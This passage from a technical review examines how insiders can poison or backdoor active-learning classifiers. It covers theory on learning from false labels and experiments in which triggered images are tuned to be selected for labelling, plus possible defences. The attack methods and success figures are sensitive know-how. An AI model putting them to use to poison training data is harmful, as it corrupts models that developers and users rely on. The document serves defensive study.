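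The last rule stops the liar from concentrating lies in the early answers. If a third of 30 answers may be false and only the total counts, the first ten could all be lies. Under the last rule, at most three of them could be. A team could impose a similar limit on its labellers only by checking their work from the first batch onward.

Real loops fall between these cases. A labeller who receives a batch of 1,000 files can read them all before answering, but the next batch depends on the answers. Pelc reports that, for a fixed number of lies and many large values of N, asking questions in two batches works as well as asking them one at a time.

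Being able to react to earlier answers matters even more when the learner can ask only above-or-below questions. Dhagat and colleagues proved that a learner who must choose all its questions in advance can locate the cut-off among only about 1/(2r) positions, however long the list, where r is the fraction of answers that may be false. If r is 1%, that is about 50 positions, or an accuracy of 2% of the list, which matches the 2% error that 100 false labels caused among 10,000. If the learner can react to the answers, their method finds the exact position among 10,000 with roughly 220 labels, even if a tenth of them are false. Ordinary binary search is fragile because it never rechecks its answers, not because it chooses questions one at a time.

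### A learner that never discards the true rule

Most classifiers are more complicated than a single cut-off. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of allowing for lies to any fixed class of rules that sort inputs into two groups. The learner starts with m unlabelled examples, of which an attacker may have altered up to a share η, or ηm examples. The attacker can change an example, its label or both. One rule in the class, h*, labels all the clean examples correctly.

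The learner works as follows:

1. It starts with every rule in the class as a candidate.
2. It goes through the examples in order. If all the remaining candidates agree on an example, it doesn't ask for the label. If any two disagree, it does.
3. After each label, it discards every candidate that has made more than ηm mistakes on the labels so far.
4. When it has gone through all m examples, it classifies a new input only if all the remaining candidates agree on it. Otherwise it abstains.

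The true rule h* always survives step 3, because it can be wrong only on altered examples, and there are at most ηm of those. Any prediction that all the surviving rules agree on is therefore correct, even if the attacker used every allowed alteration to try to get one particular input misclassified.

A rule cannot survive if it disagrees with h* on more than 2ηm of the clean examples. The learner would ask for the labels of all those examples, and the attacker could hide at most ηm of the rule's mistakes, so more than ηm would remain visible. In the cut-off example with η = 1%, only cut-offs between about 0.28 and 0.32 can survive, so the learner abstains on at most about 4% of files.

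The number of labels it asks for is, with high probability, of order θηm + θd, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two of these symbols are new:

- d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. For a cut-off d = 1, because no cut-off can mark a lower-scoring file as malicious and a higher-scoring one as benign.
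- θ is the disagreement coefficient. Take all the rules that differ from h* on at most a share s of inputs, and find the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. θ is the largest ratio of that second share to s, over all values of s above a small minimum. Cut-offs within s of 0.3 disagree over a band of width 2s, so θ = 2.

The θd term covers the labels needed to learn the rule, and the θηm term covers the extra labels needed to protect against false ones. The learner requests these extra labels even when every label is honest. Suppose all 10,000 files are labelled honestly and arrive in random order. The learner requests about 18 labels on average if it allows for no false labels, about 34 if it allows for one, about 970 if it allows for 100, and about 5,000, half the pool, if it allows for 1,000.

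Some of this extra labelling is unavoidable. The learner follows a fixed procedure, so an attacker who knows it can work out which labels the learner will request and make the first ηm of them false. The learner may therefore have no correct labels until it has requested more than ηm. If η is 5% in a pool of 10,000, for example, the first 500 labels could all be false, and a project that could collect only 300 would learn nothing reliable. The learner can therefore avoid labelling most of the pool only when η is small.

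This result applies to insiders because it assumes an attacker who can predict every request. It covers a labeller, or a data engineer who edits examples at intake or merging, as long as the total number of corrupted examples is at most ηm. For the insider described earlier, who controls 100 labels in a pool of 100,000, η is 0.1%, so large savings in labels are still possible. The result does not cover someone who can change the learner, such as an engineer who controls the acquisition function or retraining.

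### When the attacker cannot predict the learner's choices

Balcan and colleagues also study a weaker attacker, who alters the pool in advance without knowing the learner's random choices. The learner draws examples from the pool at random and passes them to an existing active-learning algorithm, so the attacker cannot arrange for the first requests to fall on altered examples. If 1% of the pool is altered, about 1% of the examples drawn will be altered too.

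The number of labels needed is then of order θd(η + ε)²/ε², again ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the extra error that the learner will accept. Unlike the earlier count, this number does not grow with the size of the pool. The factor (η + ε)²/ε² reflects the extra labels needed to aim for more accuracy than the corruption easily allows. With η = 1%, the factor is 4 when ε = 1% and 121 when ε = 0.1%.

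False labels become harder to tolerate as the learner narrows its search, because they can make up a larger share of the files it selects. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 files carry false labels, all among the 500 files closest to the cut-off. On average, false labels would make up 1% of a random sample, but 20% of a sample drawn from those 500 files, where the learner concentrates its search.

This result fits an insider at data intake who can alter the pool but doesn't know what the learner will draw. Random draws don't provide this guarantee against a labeller or anyone who edits the selected batch, because they see the learner's choices before they act. Balcan and colleagues' learner may also abstain on slightly more inputs than the one that allows for predictable requests.

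*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses a coin example to show that randomness also helps against targeted attacks on a fixed training set. A learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. An attacker who knows the next toss may change up to 100 of the 10,000. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can nearly always make the majority wrong. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A learner that chooses its prediction at random, with a probability of choosing heads that rises gradually with the number of heads it sees, is wrong much less often under the same attack.

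Their bound holds even if the attacker knows the learner's random numbers in advance, because the clean data does not depend on those numbers. An engineer who can read the random seed therefore cannot break the bound. But their learner receives all its labels at once, whereas in an active-learning loop the engineer could also use the seed to predict which examples the learner will draw.

### The theoretical case for random selection

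Balcan and colleagues' learners need a limit on the corruption. In *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) study learning from a stream of examples when the number of false labels is unknown. They begin with a standard algorithm that permanently discards rules as evidence builds up against them. An attacker who falsifies all the early labels can make it discard the best rule, and later honest labels will not restore it. A learner that receives every label, however, recovers if false labels make up a shrinking share of the total.

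A small change to the standard algorithm makes it safe as long as at most an eighth of the labels are false at each of its checkpoints. An insider who falsifies the first 100 labels would break this condition, even if only 1% of all 10,000 labels were false.

Chen, Du and Jamieson therefore designed an algorithm that never discards a rule. It gives each example a probability of being labelled, based on how much the plausible rules disagree about it. Rules that look poor still have some influence on those probabilities, so later uncorrupted labels can correct an early mistake. If C is the total amount of corruption and n the number of unlabelled examples, the algorithm needs roughly C extra labels, and the corruption adds an error of order C/n.

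An insider, who can adapt, is more dangerous than the attacker in this proof, who must plan all the corruption in advance. The paper leaves adaptive attackers as an open problem. The budget also counts false labels that the learner never requests, while a dishonest labeller falsifies only requested labels. The paper's constants are far too large for practical use. For a target error of 10%, the main theorem needs more than 70 million unlabelled examples.

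Still, the binary search shows the basic reason for labelling some randomly chosen examples. After the lie at 0.5, the learner misclassifies 20% of files. If someone honest labels 20 files chosen at random, the chance that at least one exposes the error is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. Smaller errors take more checks, about 300 for a 95% chance of exposing an error that affects 1% of files. Random checks are poor protection against targeted poisoning, because a sample of 300 from 10,000 files would include one particular spyware program only 3% of the time. Whether mixing random and uncertain examples protects neural networks has to be tested by experiment.

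### A limit that applies to every learner

Extra labels cannot remove the effect of a constant share of malicious examples. In the malicious-noise model, each example comes from the attacker with probability η, and the attacker can choose both the example and its label, knowing what the learner has done so far. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1988 that if η is greater than ε/(1 + ε), no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε, however much computing power it has. *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen and Zhang, 2021) uses this limit as the benchmark for its method.

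Suppose two rules disagree on a fraction ε = 5% of inputs. Among 100 clean examples, about five fall where the rules disagree, and their labels support the true rule. An attacker adds five more examples there with the opposite labels. The data now support both rules equally, so the learner cannot determine which is right. The attacker supplied 5 of the 105 examples, or 4.8%, which is ε/(1 + ε). Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

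Solving the formula for the error gives η/(1 − η) as the lowest error a learner can guarantee when a share η of the examples is malicious. That is about 1% if 1% of examples are malicious and 11% if 10% are. These figures are for the worst case, and a clumsy attacker would do less damage.

Active learning can come close to this limit. Shen and Zhang's learner looks for a flat boundary between two classes. It repeatedly gives less weight to suspicious outliers, then requests labels for examples near its current estimate of the boundary. It tolerates a share of malicious examples proportional to ε, and the number of labels it needs grows only with powers of the logarithm of 1/ε. But the proof assumes that the clean data follow a well-behaved, roughly bell-shaped distribution, and that the attacker can corrupt only randomly selected examples.

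Many insiders could choose which examples to corrupt. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, covers a stronger attacker who inspects a whole set of clean examples before deciding which to replace, as a data engineer could. The same limit applies, and a similar method still tolerates a corrupted share proportional to ε. However, in each phase this attacker must settle the labels before learning which ones the learner will request, whereas a labeller can decide whether to falsify a label after the learner requests it.

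The attacker's share of the labels in each round matters too. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) points out that algorithms for malicious noise rely heavily on having many clean examples in every round. An insider who supplies 1% of all labels could still supply most of the labels in a small batch.

### What the theory leaves out

None of these results gives a useful guarantee for a deep neural network. Balcan and colleagues' learner must know where all the surviving rules agree, which is practical for cut-offs but not for networks with millions of parameters. A network's VC dimension, d, also tends to grow with its number of parameters. Under targeted poisoning of a fixed training set, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη, even when some rule in the class is perfect. If d is one million, this error reaches 100% when one example in a million is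 false, ignoring constants. A real network may do much better than this worst case.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that, even without an attacker, theorists have proved exponential savings in labels only for very special cases, and that such savings are impossible in general. The cut-off is one of these special cases, so it exaggerates both the savings from active learning and how much of them an attacker can take away.

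Most of the guarantees also assume that some rule in the class is perfect on clean data. Malware analysts can disagree about whether an aggressive advertising app is malicious, and no simple rule will match all their labels. If the best rule disagrees with 200 honest labels and the learner allows for only 100 false ones, the learner may discard that rule even with no attacker involved. Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee, in which a confident prediction can be wrong only if every low-error rule in the class is wrong too. It requires specifying in advance how many honest labels the best rule will disagree with. Chornomaz and colleagues found that without a perfect rule, the best achievable extra error under targeted poisoning rises from order dη to order √(dη). With d = 1 and η = 1%, it rises from about 1% to about 10%.

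The theory also fits backdoors poorly, because a model could satisfy a strict bound on its average error and still contain one. Balcan and colleagues' guarantee handles backdoors better because it covers every input on which the surviving rules agree, including inputs with a trigger, as long as h* labels those inputs correctly.

The corruption budget is the hardest number to supply in practice. Simple searches don't require it. *Robust and adaptive search* (2017) gives a method that adapts to however many lies occur, and in the cut-off example it needs at most about 26 labels if there is one lie. More complicated settings often still require a limit. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies systems that learn by trial and error from people's judgements, and it gives the learner an upper bound on the number of flipped labels. It also allows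 only one label for each attempt, so the learner can't ask again.

Developers can't know how many labels an insider will falsify, but they can limit how many one account may submit. If each account may submit 100 labels per batch for ten batches, one dishonest labeller can falsify at most 1,000, so 1,000 is a safe value of ηm. It isn't safe if two labellers collude, because together they could falsify up to 2,000.

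## Experiments in which poisoned examples are made likely to be selected

If the learner labels only a small random share of the pool, most of the examples an attacker altered before they entered it will go unlabelled. Several research groups have tested whether a simulated attacker can get more of them selected by exploiting the acquisition function. Most of these experiments assume honest labels, so their results apply mainly to insiders at data intake, such as data engineers, suppliers and anyone else with upload rights.

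### Why an attacker can exploit the scores

Rules based on uncertainty favour examples that are unusual for the current model, such as a blurred photograph or an app that combines features of two malware families. This is useful when the oddity is genuine, because the model usually learns more from unfamiliar examples. But the uncertainty score depends only on the model's predictions, so anyone who can work out those predictions in advance can also work out which examples the developers will send for labelling.

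Suppose a pool holds 10,000 images, the developers label 100 per round for ten rounds, and an attacker has altered 50 images. With random selection, the first batch has only a 39% chance of containing any altered images, and about five will have entered training by the end. If all 50 score higher than every other image, they all enter in the first round and make up half of that batch, despite being only 0.5% of the pool.

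For the attack to work, the labeller must also accept the selected image as an ordinary example of its class, and the image must mislead the model even with a correct label. An insider who edits the batch after selection, as in Mendez's experiments, does not need to influence the scores.

### One planted point per round

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*, argued that security systems especially need active learning, because attackers keep changing their methods and new behaviour needs new labels. They also warned that selection creates weaknesses of its own, and proposed a software testbed for studying them. Theirs is the attack that Miller and colleagues criticised in 2017 for assuming that the attacker knows the true data distribution. (The first author of the 2014 paper is Brad Miller, and that of the 2017 paper is David Miller.)

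In the 2014 attack, the attacker adds one point to the pool each round, close to the classifier's current boundary, where uncertainty is highest. The attacker picks the point that will reduce accuracy most once it is labelled. According to the 2017 paper, this seems to work only if the labeller gets some of the planted points wrong, although the original description isn't clear about this. The 2017 paper calls frequent mislabelling unrealistic, which is fair if the attacker is an outsider and the labellers are honest. But a dishonest labeller could supply those wrong labels. The 2014 attack may therefore be a better model of two colluding insiders, one who uploads points and one who labels them, than of the outsider it was meant to describe.

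Miller and colleagues then tested whether a similar attack could work with honest labels. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The first task used artificial points from two overlapping clusters. The learner started with ten labelled points, requested one label at a time from a pool of 190, and retrained after each label. The attacker knew all the data and the current boundary. Before each selection, the attacker planted a point on that boundary, choosing the one whose label they expected to help the classifier least.

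When the learner selected purely by uncertainty, it chose the planted point every time. Accuracy suffered for about the first 15 labels and then recovered, because correct labels for points near the true boundary eventually help to locate it. Miller and colleagues say false labels would probably have made the damage last, but they did not test this.

The attack delayed learning much more in the second task, which was to tell handwritten fives from sixes in 784-pixel images. Miller and colleagues ran ten trials for each task and compared several ways of selecting examples. One alternative to uncertainty was expected utility, in which the program tries both possible labels for each candidate, retrains, and estimates how reliable the new classifier would be across all the data. A mixed strategy chose at random between expected utility and uncertainty for each label.

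| Selection on the digits | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | Best | Worst |
| Expected utility only | Fast early progress, then a poorer final classifier | Same pattern |
| Random only | Poor | Good |
| Mixed, with 25–75% by expected utility | Similar results at every mixture | Better as the share chosen by expected utility rises |

Mixing uncertainty sampling with expected utility worked because it reduced the attacker's share of the labels. Under pure uncertainty sampling, every new label went to a planted point. When expected utility made 75% of the choices, uncertainty sampling could assign only about a quarter of the labels to planted points. Expected utility was unlikely to select these points, since the attacker had picked them for their low expected utility. Using expected utility alone wasn't a good solution either, because it selected too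 many examples from one class.

This is useful evidence about the direction of the effect, but the datasets were tiny and the classifiers simple. Some of the planted digit images also looked like a five and a six printed on top of each other. The oracle that labelled them was another support vector machine, trained on the whole dataset, which could only output five or six. A human labeller might have rejected such images, but an automated labeller without an "unsure" option would have labelled them, as the oracle did.

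The attacker in this experiment needs to read the model after every label, which a labeller could not do, though an engineer might. The attacker can also plant as many points as the learner can request labels for. An insider limited to 1% of the data would have far less influence than the digits experiment suggests.

### Triggers that pass selection and honest labelling

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) extended the idea to neural networks and backdoors. The attacker can query the model and submit unlabelled images, but can't read its parameters or change labels. The attacker trains a separate network to produce a faint noise pattern that people will overlook but makes the model uncertain. Adding this trigger to pictures of Rottweilers makes the model likely to select them for labelling, and a labeller correctly marks them "Rottweiler". After retraining, the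 model associates the pattern with that breed. The attacker can then add a stronger version of the pattern to an unrelated picture to make the model classify it as a Rottweiler.

This attack took up to 520,000 queries. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that stopping the queries early did not necessarily prevent the victim from learning the trigger, but tended to make the trigger easier to see. Limiting queries might therefore help labellers notice the trigger, even if it doesn't stop the attack.

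The simulated learner was stream-based and requested a label for any image whose margin was below 0.3. This made the attacker's task easier than in pool-based learning, where a planted image also has to rank above the others to be selected.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack reached success rates above 90% with triggered images making up less than 0.1% of the training data. One experiment used 778 triggered images, or about 0.06% of the data. But all 778 had the same label, and an average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images, so they would have made up more than a third of their class. A count of new examples by class would show a large, sudden increase.

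The attack succeeded less often on smaller images, where Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested only the harder case in which the attacker sees predicted labels but not confidence scores. After 50 rounds of retraining, success averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 48% on SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). On CIFAR-10, the attacker used about 28 triggered images per round, compared with 5,000 training images in the target class. Four networks of different sizes had success rates of 64% to 82%, with no clear trend.

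Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that an attack succeeded more often when they added 256 triggered images in each of two rounds than when they added 512 in one. The second round also gave the model another period of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the images out. But it does show that an insider can work gradually without making the attack less successful, and anyone who inspects a single batch will see only half of the triggered images.

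#### The test with human labellers

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the selection and labelling steps on Amazon SageMaker, the platform that includes the Ground Truth service described earlier. They used their own model so the test would not affect anyone else's. SageMaker's default rule sent an image to human workers if its margin was below 0.5, and every triggered image met that condition. They then mixed 210 triggered images with 790 clean ones and had three workers label each image.

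The workers gave the intended label to 98.1% of the triggered images, compared with 99.1% of the clean ones. They marked the other four triggered images "unsure" and gave none a wrong label. Asking more people would not have helped, because the labels were correct.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ended the test once the labels came back. They did not retrain a model on the labels, and inferred the final effect from their simulations. The test is therefore good evidence that altered images can get through a commercial labelling process, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack on one.

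#### Training the model to ignore small changes

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried adversarially robust training as a defence, which penalises a model when small changes to an image alter its prediction. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the attack's success rate from over 60% to 15.5% with a weaker trigger and 23.2% with a stronger one. They concluded that the defence makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

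At the strength used, the defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 90%, compared with 95% for a normally trained model. A malware team might find that drop unacceptable, since five more errors in every 100 apps would create a lot of work. A stronger version of the defence lowered accuracy to 81%.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that theirs is not an insider attack, and contrast it with one in which a company's own staff put a backdoor into a model before releasing it. Still, most of the results should apply to an employee or supplier who can submit images. Staff may also be able to query an internal copy of the model, where half a million queries could look like routine testing.

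### Raising the uncertainty of poisoned images

Zhi and colleagues studied the same problem in pool-based active learning. In their attack, ALA, someone who can read the current model adds a trigger to uncertain images of one class. The attacker then makes small changes to each image's noise, blur, brightness and contrast to raise its score, and keeps the version with the highest entropy. This tuning step is the main difference from an ordinary clean-label backdoor.

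Zhi and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. In each case, a trained model had to adapt to distorted images. To build the pool, they distorted each test image repeatedly until the model misclassified it, so the model was initially wrong about the entire pool. Real pools also contain many easy images, and it isn't clear whether that would make the attack easier or harder. The poisoned images would compete with fewer uncertain images, but the model might also learn a new pattern less easily.

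For the main CIFAR-10 result, the attacker altered 0.5% of the pool and used a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The learner labelled a tenth of the pool over ten rounds:

| Acquisition function | Poisoned images selected, before tuning | After tuning | Attack success, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
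| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

An attack success rate of 10% means roughly no effect, because about a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, which is one of ten. When a different trigger failed completely on SVHN, the measured rate was 10.1%. The attack therefore raised the rate about 6 percentage points above this baseline under random selection and about 34 under entropy selection.

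Part of that gain came from choosing uncertain images to alter, which raised success from 14.6% under random selection to 29.7% under entropy. Tuning then added another 14 points.

The comparison that makes margin selection look safer isn't entirely fair, because the attacker tuned the images for high entropy. The margin rule can rank the same images quite differently, as it did with apps A and B. Zhi and colleagues note that their method could use any uncertainty score, and an engineer on the team would know which one it uses. Developers shouldn't count on margin selection as a defence until someone has tested it against an attack designed for it.

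#### Most of the effect comes in the first round

The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images, so the attacker altered 50 and each batch held 100. With entropy selection, the learner chose 89.4% of the poisoned images in the first round. They made up about 45 of the first 100 labels, but 4.5% of all the labels by round ten. All 45 images show the same kind of object, whereas a balanced batch would contain about ten images from each class. As with ImageNet, counting the images in each class could expose the attack.

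The backdoor also formed early. With entropy selection and a shorter period of tuning, attack success was 39.1% after one round and 43.6% after ten. The paper's round-by-round data appear to have two labels swapped, but the other tables make the correct labels clear.

Poisoned images that missed the first round were rarely selected later. Under margin selection, 67.6% of the poisoned images remained in the pool after round one. Over the next nine rounds, margin selection reduced that share by only 3 percentage points, whereas random selection would have reduced it by about 6. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first retraining moved the model's decision boundaries, so images tuned for the old model no longer scored highly.

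These results are less reassuring about insiders, because the images were prepared before the first round, and an engineer with continuing access could prepare new ones from each updated model. But an attacker who has only a copy of last month's model may gain little from it if the model has changed enough since.

#### The headline figure

Zhi and colleagues report success rates of up to 94% in their abstract, a figure that comes from SVHN with 1% of the pool poisoned. All the results below use the wave trigger after full tuning. For the last column, they forced every poisoned image into the first batch.

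| Data and share of pool poisoned | Random | Margin | Entropy | Least confidence | All forced into round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 16.4% | 30.0% | 43.7% | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 19.9% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 52.2% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5% | 18.1% | 21.7% | 29.0% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 21.6% | 27.0% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 64.6% | 77.3% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
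| SVHN, 1% | 84.4% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

On SVHN with 1% poisoning, random selection gives 84.4%, so exploiting entropy adds less than 10 points. The model learns this trigger easily on SVHN, regardless of how the poisoned images are selected. CIFAR-10 provides better evidence that the acquisition function matters, because exploiting entropy adds about 27 or 28 points there.

Doubling the number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 raised attack success under entropy sampling by only 4 points, because the first batch had only 100 places for which the poisoned images displaced one another. They took about 73 of those places. An insider would gain little from the extra images, and almost any reviewer would find the batch strange.

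Small differences in the table mean little. For SVHN with 0.5% poisoning, success under random selection ranged from 51.1% to 74.0% across four levels of tuning, although tuning should hardly matter when selection is random. Zhi and colleagues call the last column an estimated upper bound, but several results exceed it, so it is better treated as a point of comparison than as a limit. The table gives averages, and success varied widely between target classes. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, it exceeded 70% for some and was below 30% for others.

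A second trigger, built from small changes that make the original object harder for a model to recognise, did much worse. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, entropy selection took 81% of the poisoned images, yet the attack succeeded only 25% of the time. When the researchers forced all the poisoned images into the first round, it succeeded 55.1% of the time. The 19% that entropy selection missed seem too few to explain that gap. Perhaps the tuning that made images likely to be selected also weakened the trigger, though the paper doesn't test this.

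Monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. With entropy selection and the wave trigger at 0.5%, the final model classified 55.2% of the clean distorted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 55.0% for a model trained without poison.

### The attacker needs the actual model

Zhi and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't reach the developers' model and prepares the poisoned images using a substitute. Some substitutes had a different architecture, and others had the same design but different random starting values. Two equally accurate models can be uncertain about different images, and with both kinds of substitute the learner selected poisoned images about as often as random selection would. Attack success was also about the same as under random selection. Standard techniques for making an attack work across models did not help.

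This is probably the paper's most important result for insider risk, because an employee who can read the real model gets the full benefit of active learning, while an outsider who imitates the model gets little.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues succeeded without reading the model's parameters, but their attacker queried the actual model, whereas the attacker in the failed tests had only a substitute. In both sets of results, the attacker needs the real model's answers. ALA's tuning step uses only the model's scores, so an employee with unlimited access to those scores might be able to carry it out without opening the parameter file. If so, restricting who can download the model would be only a partial safeguard, and internal query access would matter too.

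The result also suggests a defence in which developers score the pool with a second model, trained from different random starting values, and restrict access to it. Images tuned for the main model should then be selected at about the rate expected by chance. Nobody has shown that this works in practice, and it would fail against anyone who can query the second model. It would also add computing time to every round, though perhaps not much for small models.

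### An attack through a public feature extractor

Some attackers don't need the developers' model. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) studied systems that combine active learning with transfer learning, which is common when labels are scarce. In these systems, a large public network, called the feature extractor, converts each image or recording into a list of numbers. Developers leave this network unchanged and train only a small classifier, called the head, on those numbers.

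The attacker in this study knows which public network the developers use, but doesn't know the head or the acquisition function. The attacker adds slight noise to images of different classes so that the extractor gives all of them nearly the same list of numbers. People still see a bird, a horse or a dog and label each correctly, so the head receives nearly identical inputs with contradictory labels.

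The head can't do better than guess on such inputs. If ten classes are equally represented among the poisoned images, its best prediction is a probability of 0.1 for each class. That produces a least-confidence score of 0.9, a margin of 0 and an entropy of 2.303, each the most uncertain value possible for ten classes. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of the three scores the developers use, although Müller and Böttinger tested only entropy.

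In the experiments, the learner started with 20 clean labels and requested 500 more from a pool containing 500 poisoned examples. STL is another set of photographs, and the audio consists of ten spoken commands:

| Data | Head | Poisoned examples selected | Expected by chance | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 1 layer | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
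| STL | 2 layers | 86.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 layer | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 layers | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Audio | 1 layer | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Audio | 2 layers | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The abstract reports a drop from 86% to 34%, but adding a second layer to the head reduced the drop on STL to about 14 points. One likely reason is that more clean images were labelled. With one layer, all 500 new labels went to poisoned images, leaving only the 20 clean labels from the start. With two layers, 70 of the new labels went to clean images. The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from contradictory labels and how much from having so few clean ones.

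Either way, the developers would have paid for 500 labels and gained almost nothing from them. They would probably have noticed, because this attack, unlike a backdoor, lowers overall accuracy, and a fall of 50 points is hard to overlook if someone keeps a clean test set. The attack is a more serious threat to a new project, where nobody yet knows what accuracy to expect.

An insider can carry out this attack just by supplying images and knowing that the team uses a popular public network, so restrictions on the team's own model would not help. Müller and Böttinger found one complete defence, which was to train the feature extractor along with the head so that the extractor learns to tell the poisoned images apart. But this needs many more labels than a new project has, as well as more computing power, and the model can overfit a small dataset. By the time the team has enough labels, the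 attacker may already have used up much of the budget.

### Would mixed selection protect a neural network?

Mixed selection appeared to be a simple remedy in the 2017 digits experiment, and Miller and colleagues still described it as the proposed defence in their 2019 survey. Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomising or combining several acquisition functions, but they tested only pure strategies. One of these was random selection, which is one extreme of a mixture. It removed most of the attack's effect on CIFAR-10, but using it means giving up active learning.

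Mixing random and uncertainty-based selection may help less than the digits experiment suggests. In that experiment the attacker planted one point for every label, so reducing the share of uncertainty-based choices reduced the attacker's share of the labels. The CIFAR-10 experiment had only 50 poisoned images. If the developers chose half of each 100-image batch at random and half by entropy, the entropy half would still have room for all 50 in the first round. If they chose 75% at random, the entropy-based portion would have room for 25, and the others could enter later if they still scored highly.

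Mixing limits the total number of labels an attacker can capture, but it may not protect against a small set of well-placed examples. ALA's poisoned images scored poorly after the first retraining, so if fewer were selected in the first round, many of the rest might never be selected. An engineer who updates the images every round could prevent that. Measuring how much protection a given mixture provides would require an experiment with a neural network.

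The labels on the randomly chosen images in a mixture can also expose general errors, as in the binary search, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because clean images don't contain the trigger.

Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through selection and remove it before training. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) treats a poisoned dataset as a mixture of two tasks, the real one and the backdoor. It uses entropy measured over the course of training to pick a subset, or coreset, that represents the real task. Because the method does not try to recover every clean example, it is less likely to keep poisoned ones.

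The method is for training sets that already have labels. Discarding clean examples is more wasteful in active learning, where developers paid for each label because they expected it to be useful. Genuinely new examples can also look suspicious, which is a problem for anomaly detection in general. The small size of each round also makes filtering harder. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, poisoned images made up only about 4.5% of all the labels but 45% of the first batch, so a filter that relies on the real task being dominant might work much better on the accumulated data than on that batch alone.

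## Experiments in which the selected batch is altered

An attacker who alters examples after the model has chosen its batch can be sure that all of them enter training. The fullest test of this kind of access is Mendez's master's thesis at TU Delft, in which a program rather than human labellers supplied the true labels.

Mendez used three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and CIFAR-10. The experiments tested a small network with about half a million parameters and two larger standard designs, ResNet (11 million) and Inception (22 million). Each model started with labels for about 2% of the images. In every round it selected the 500, 1,000 or 1,500 images it was least confident about, the attacker altered 1% or 5% of them, and the model trained for five epochs. Mendez ran up to 15 rounds, with five random seeds for each setting.

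In the main experiment, the attacker added a white square or a checkerboard to each image and changed its label to the target class. The attacks ranged from 5 altered images per round (75 over 15 rounds) to 75 per round (1,125 in total).

### Success depended on the images and the network

The table shows average attack success after the last round. The first figure in each cell is for 5 altered images in a batch of 500, and the second is for 75 in a batch of 1,500.

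| Data | Small network | ResNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89%, 99% | 28%, 69% | 77%, 81% |
| GTSRB | 65%, 95% | 13%, 73% | 44%, 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8%, 65% | 8%, 35% | 67%, 70% |

With five altered images per round, the attack on the small network succeeded about 90% of the time on MNIST but less than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, no better than chance with ten classes. Mendez suggests that a white square stands out among simple grey digits, while CIFAR-10 photographs vary so much in colour, texture and background that the network has many other features to learn.

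The Inception results are harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, altering fifteen times as many images per round raised the attack's success rate by only 3 points. The results don't include a baseline for how often an unpoisoned Inception model puts triggered images in the target class, which would help to interpret them.

Mendez also tried triggers that grew stronger over the rounds or arrived in separate pieces. In the graphs, these usually took longer to work than constant triggers, but the tables list identical figures for constant and gradual triggers.

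### Altering images before or after selection

Mendez compared the two kinds of access directly by training two small networks in parallel, each for 15 rounds of 1,500 images. One attacker altered 1% or 5% of the pool before selection, while the other altered 1% or 5% of each batch after selection. Both chose images at random and used one of two triggers, a faint layer of noise or a slight warping of the image.

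| Data and trigger | Before, 1% | After, 1% | Before, 5% | After, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 86.8% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, warping | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB, noise | 53.7% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| GTSRB, warping | 62.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
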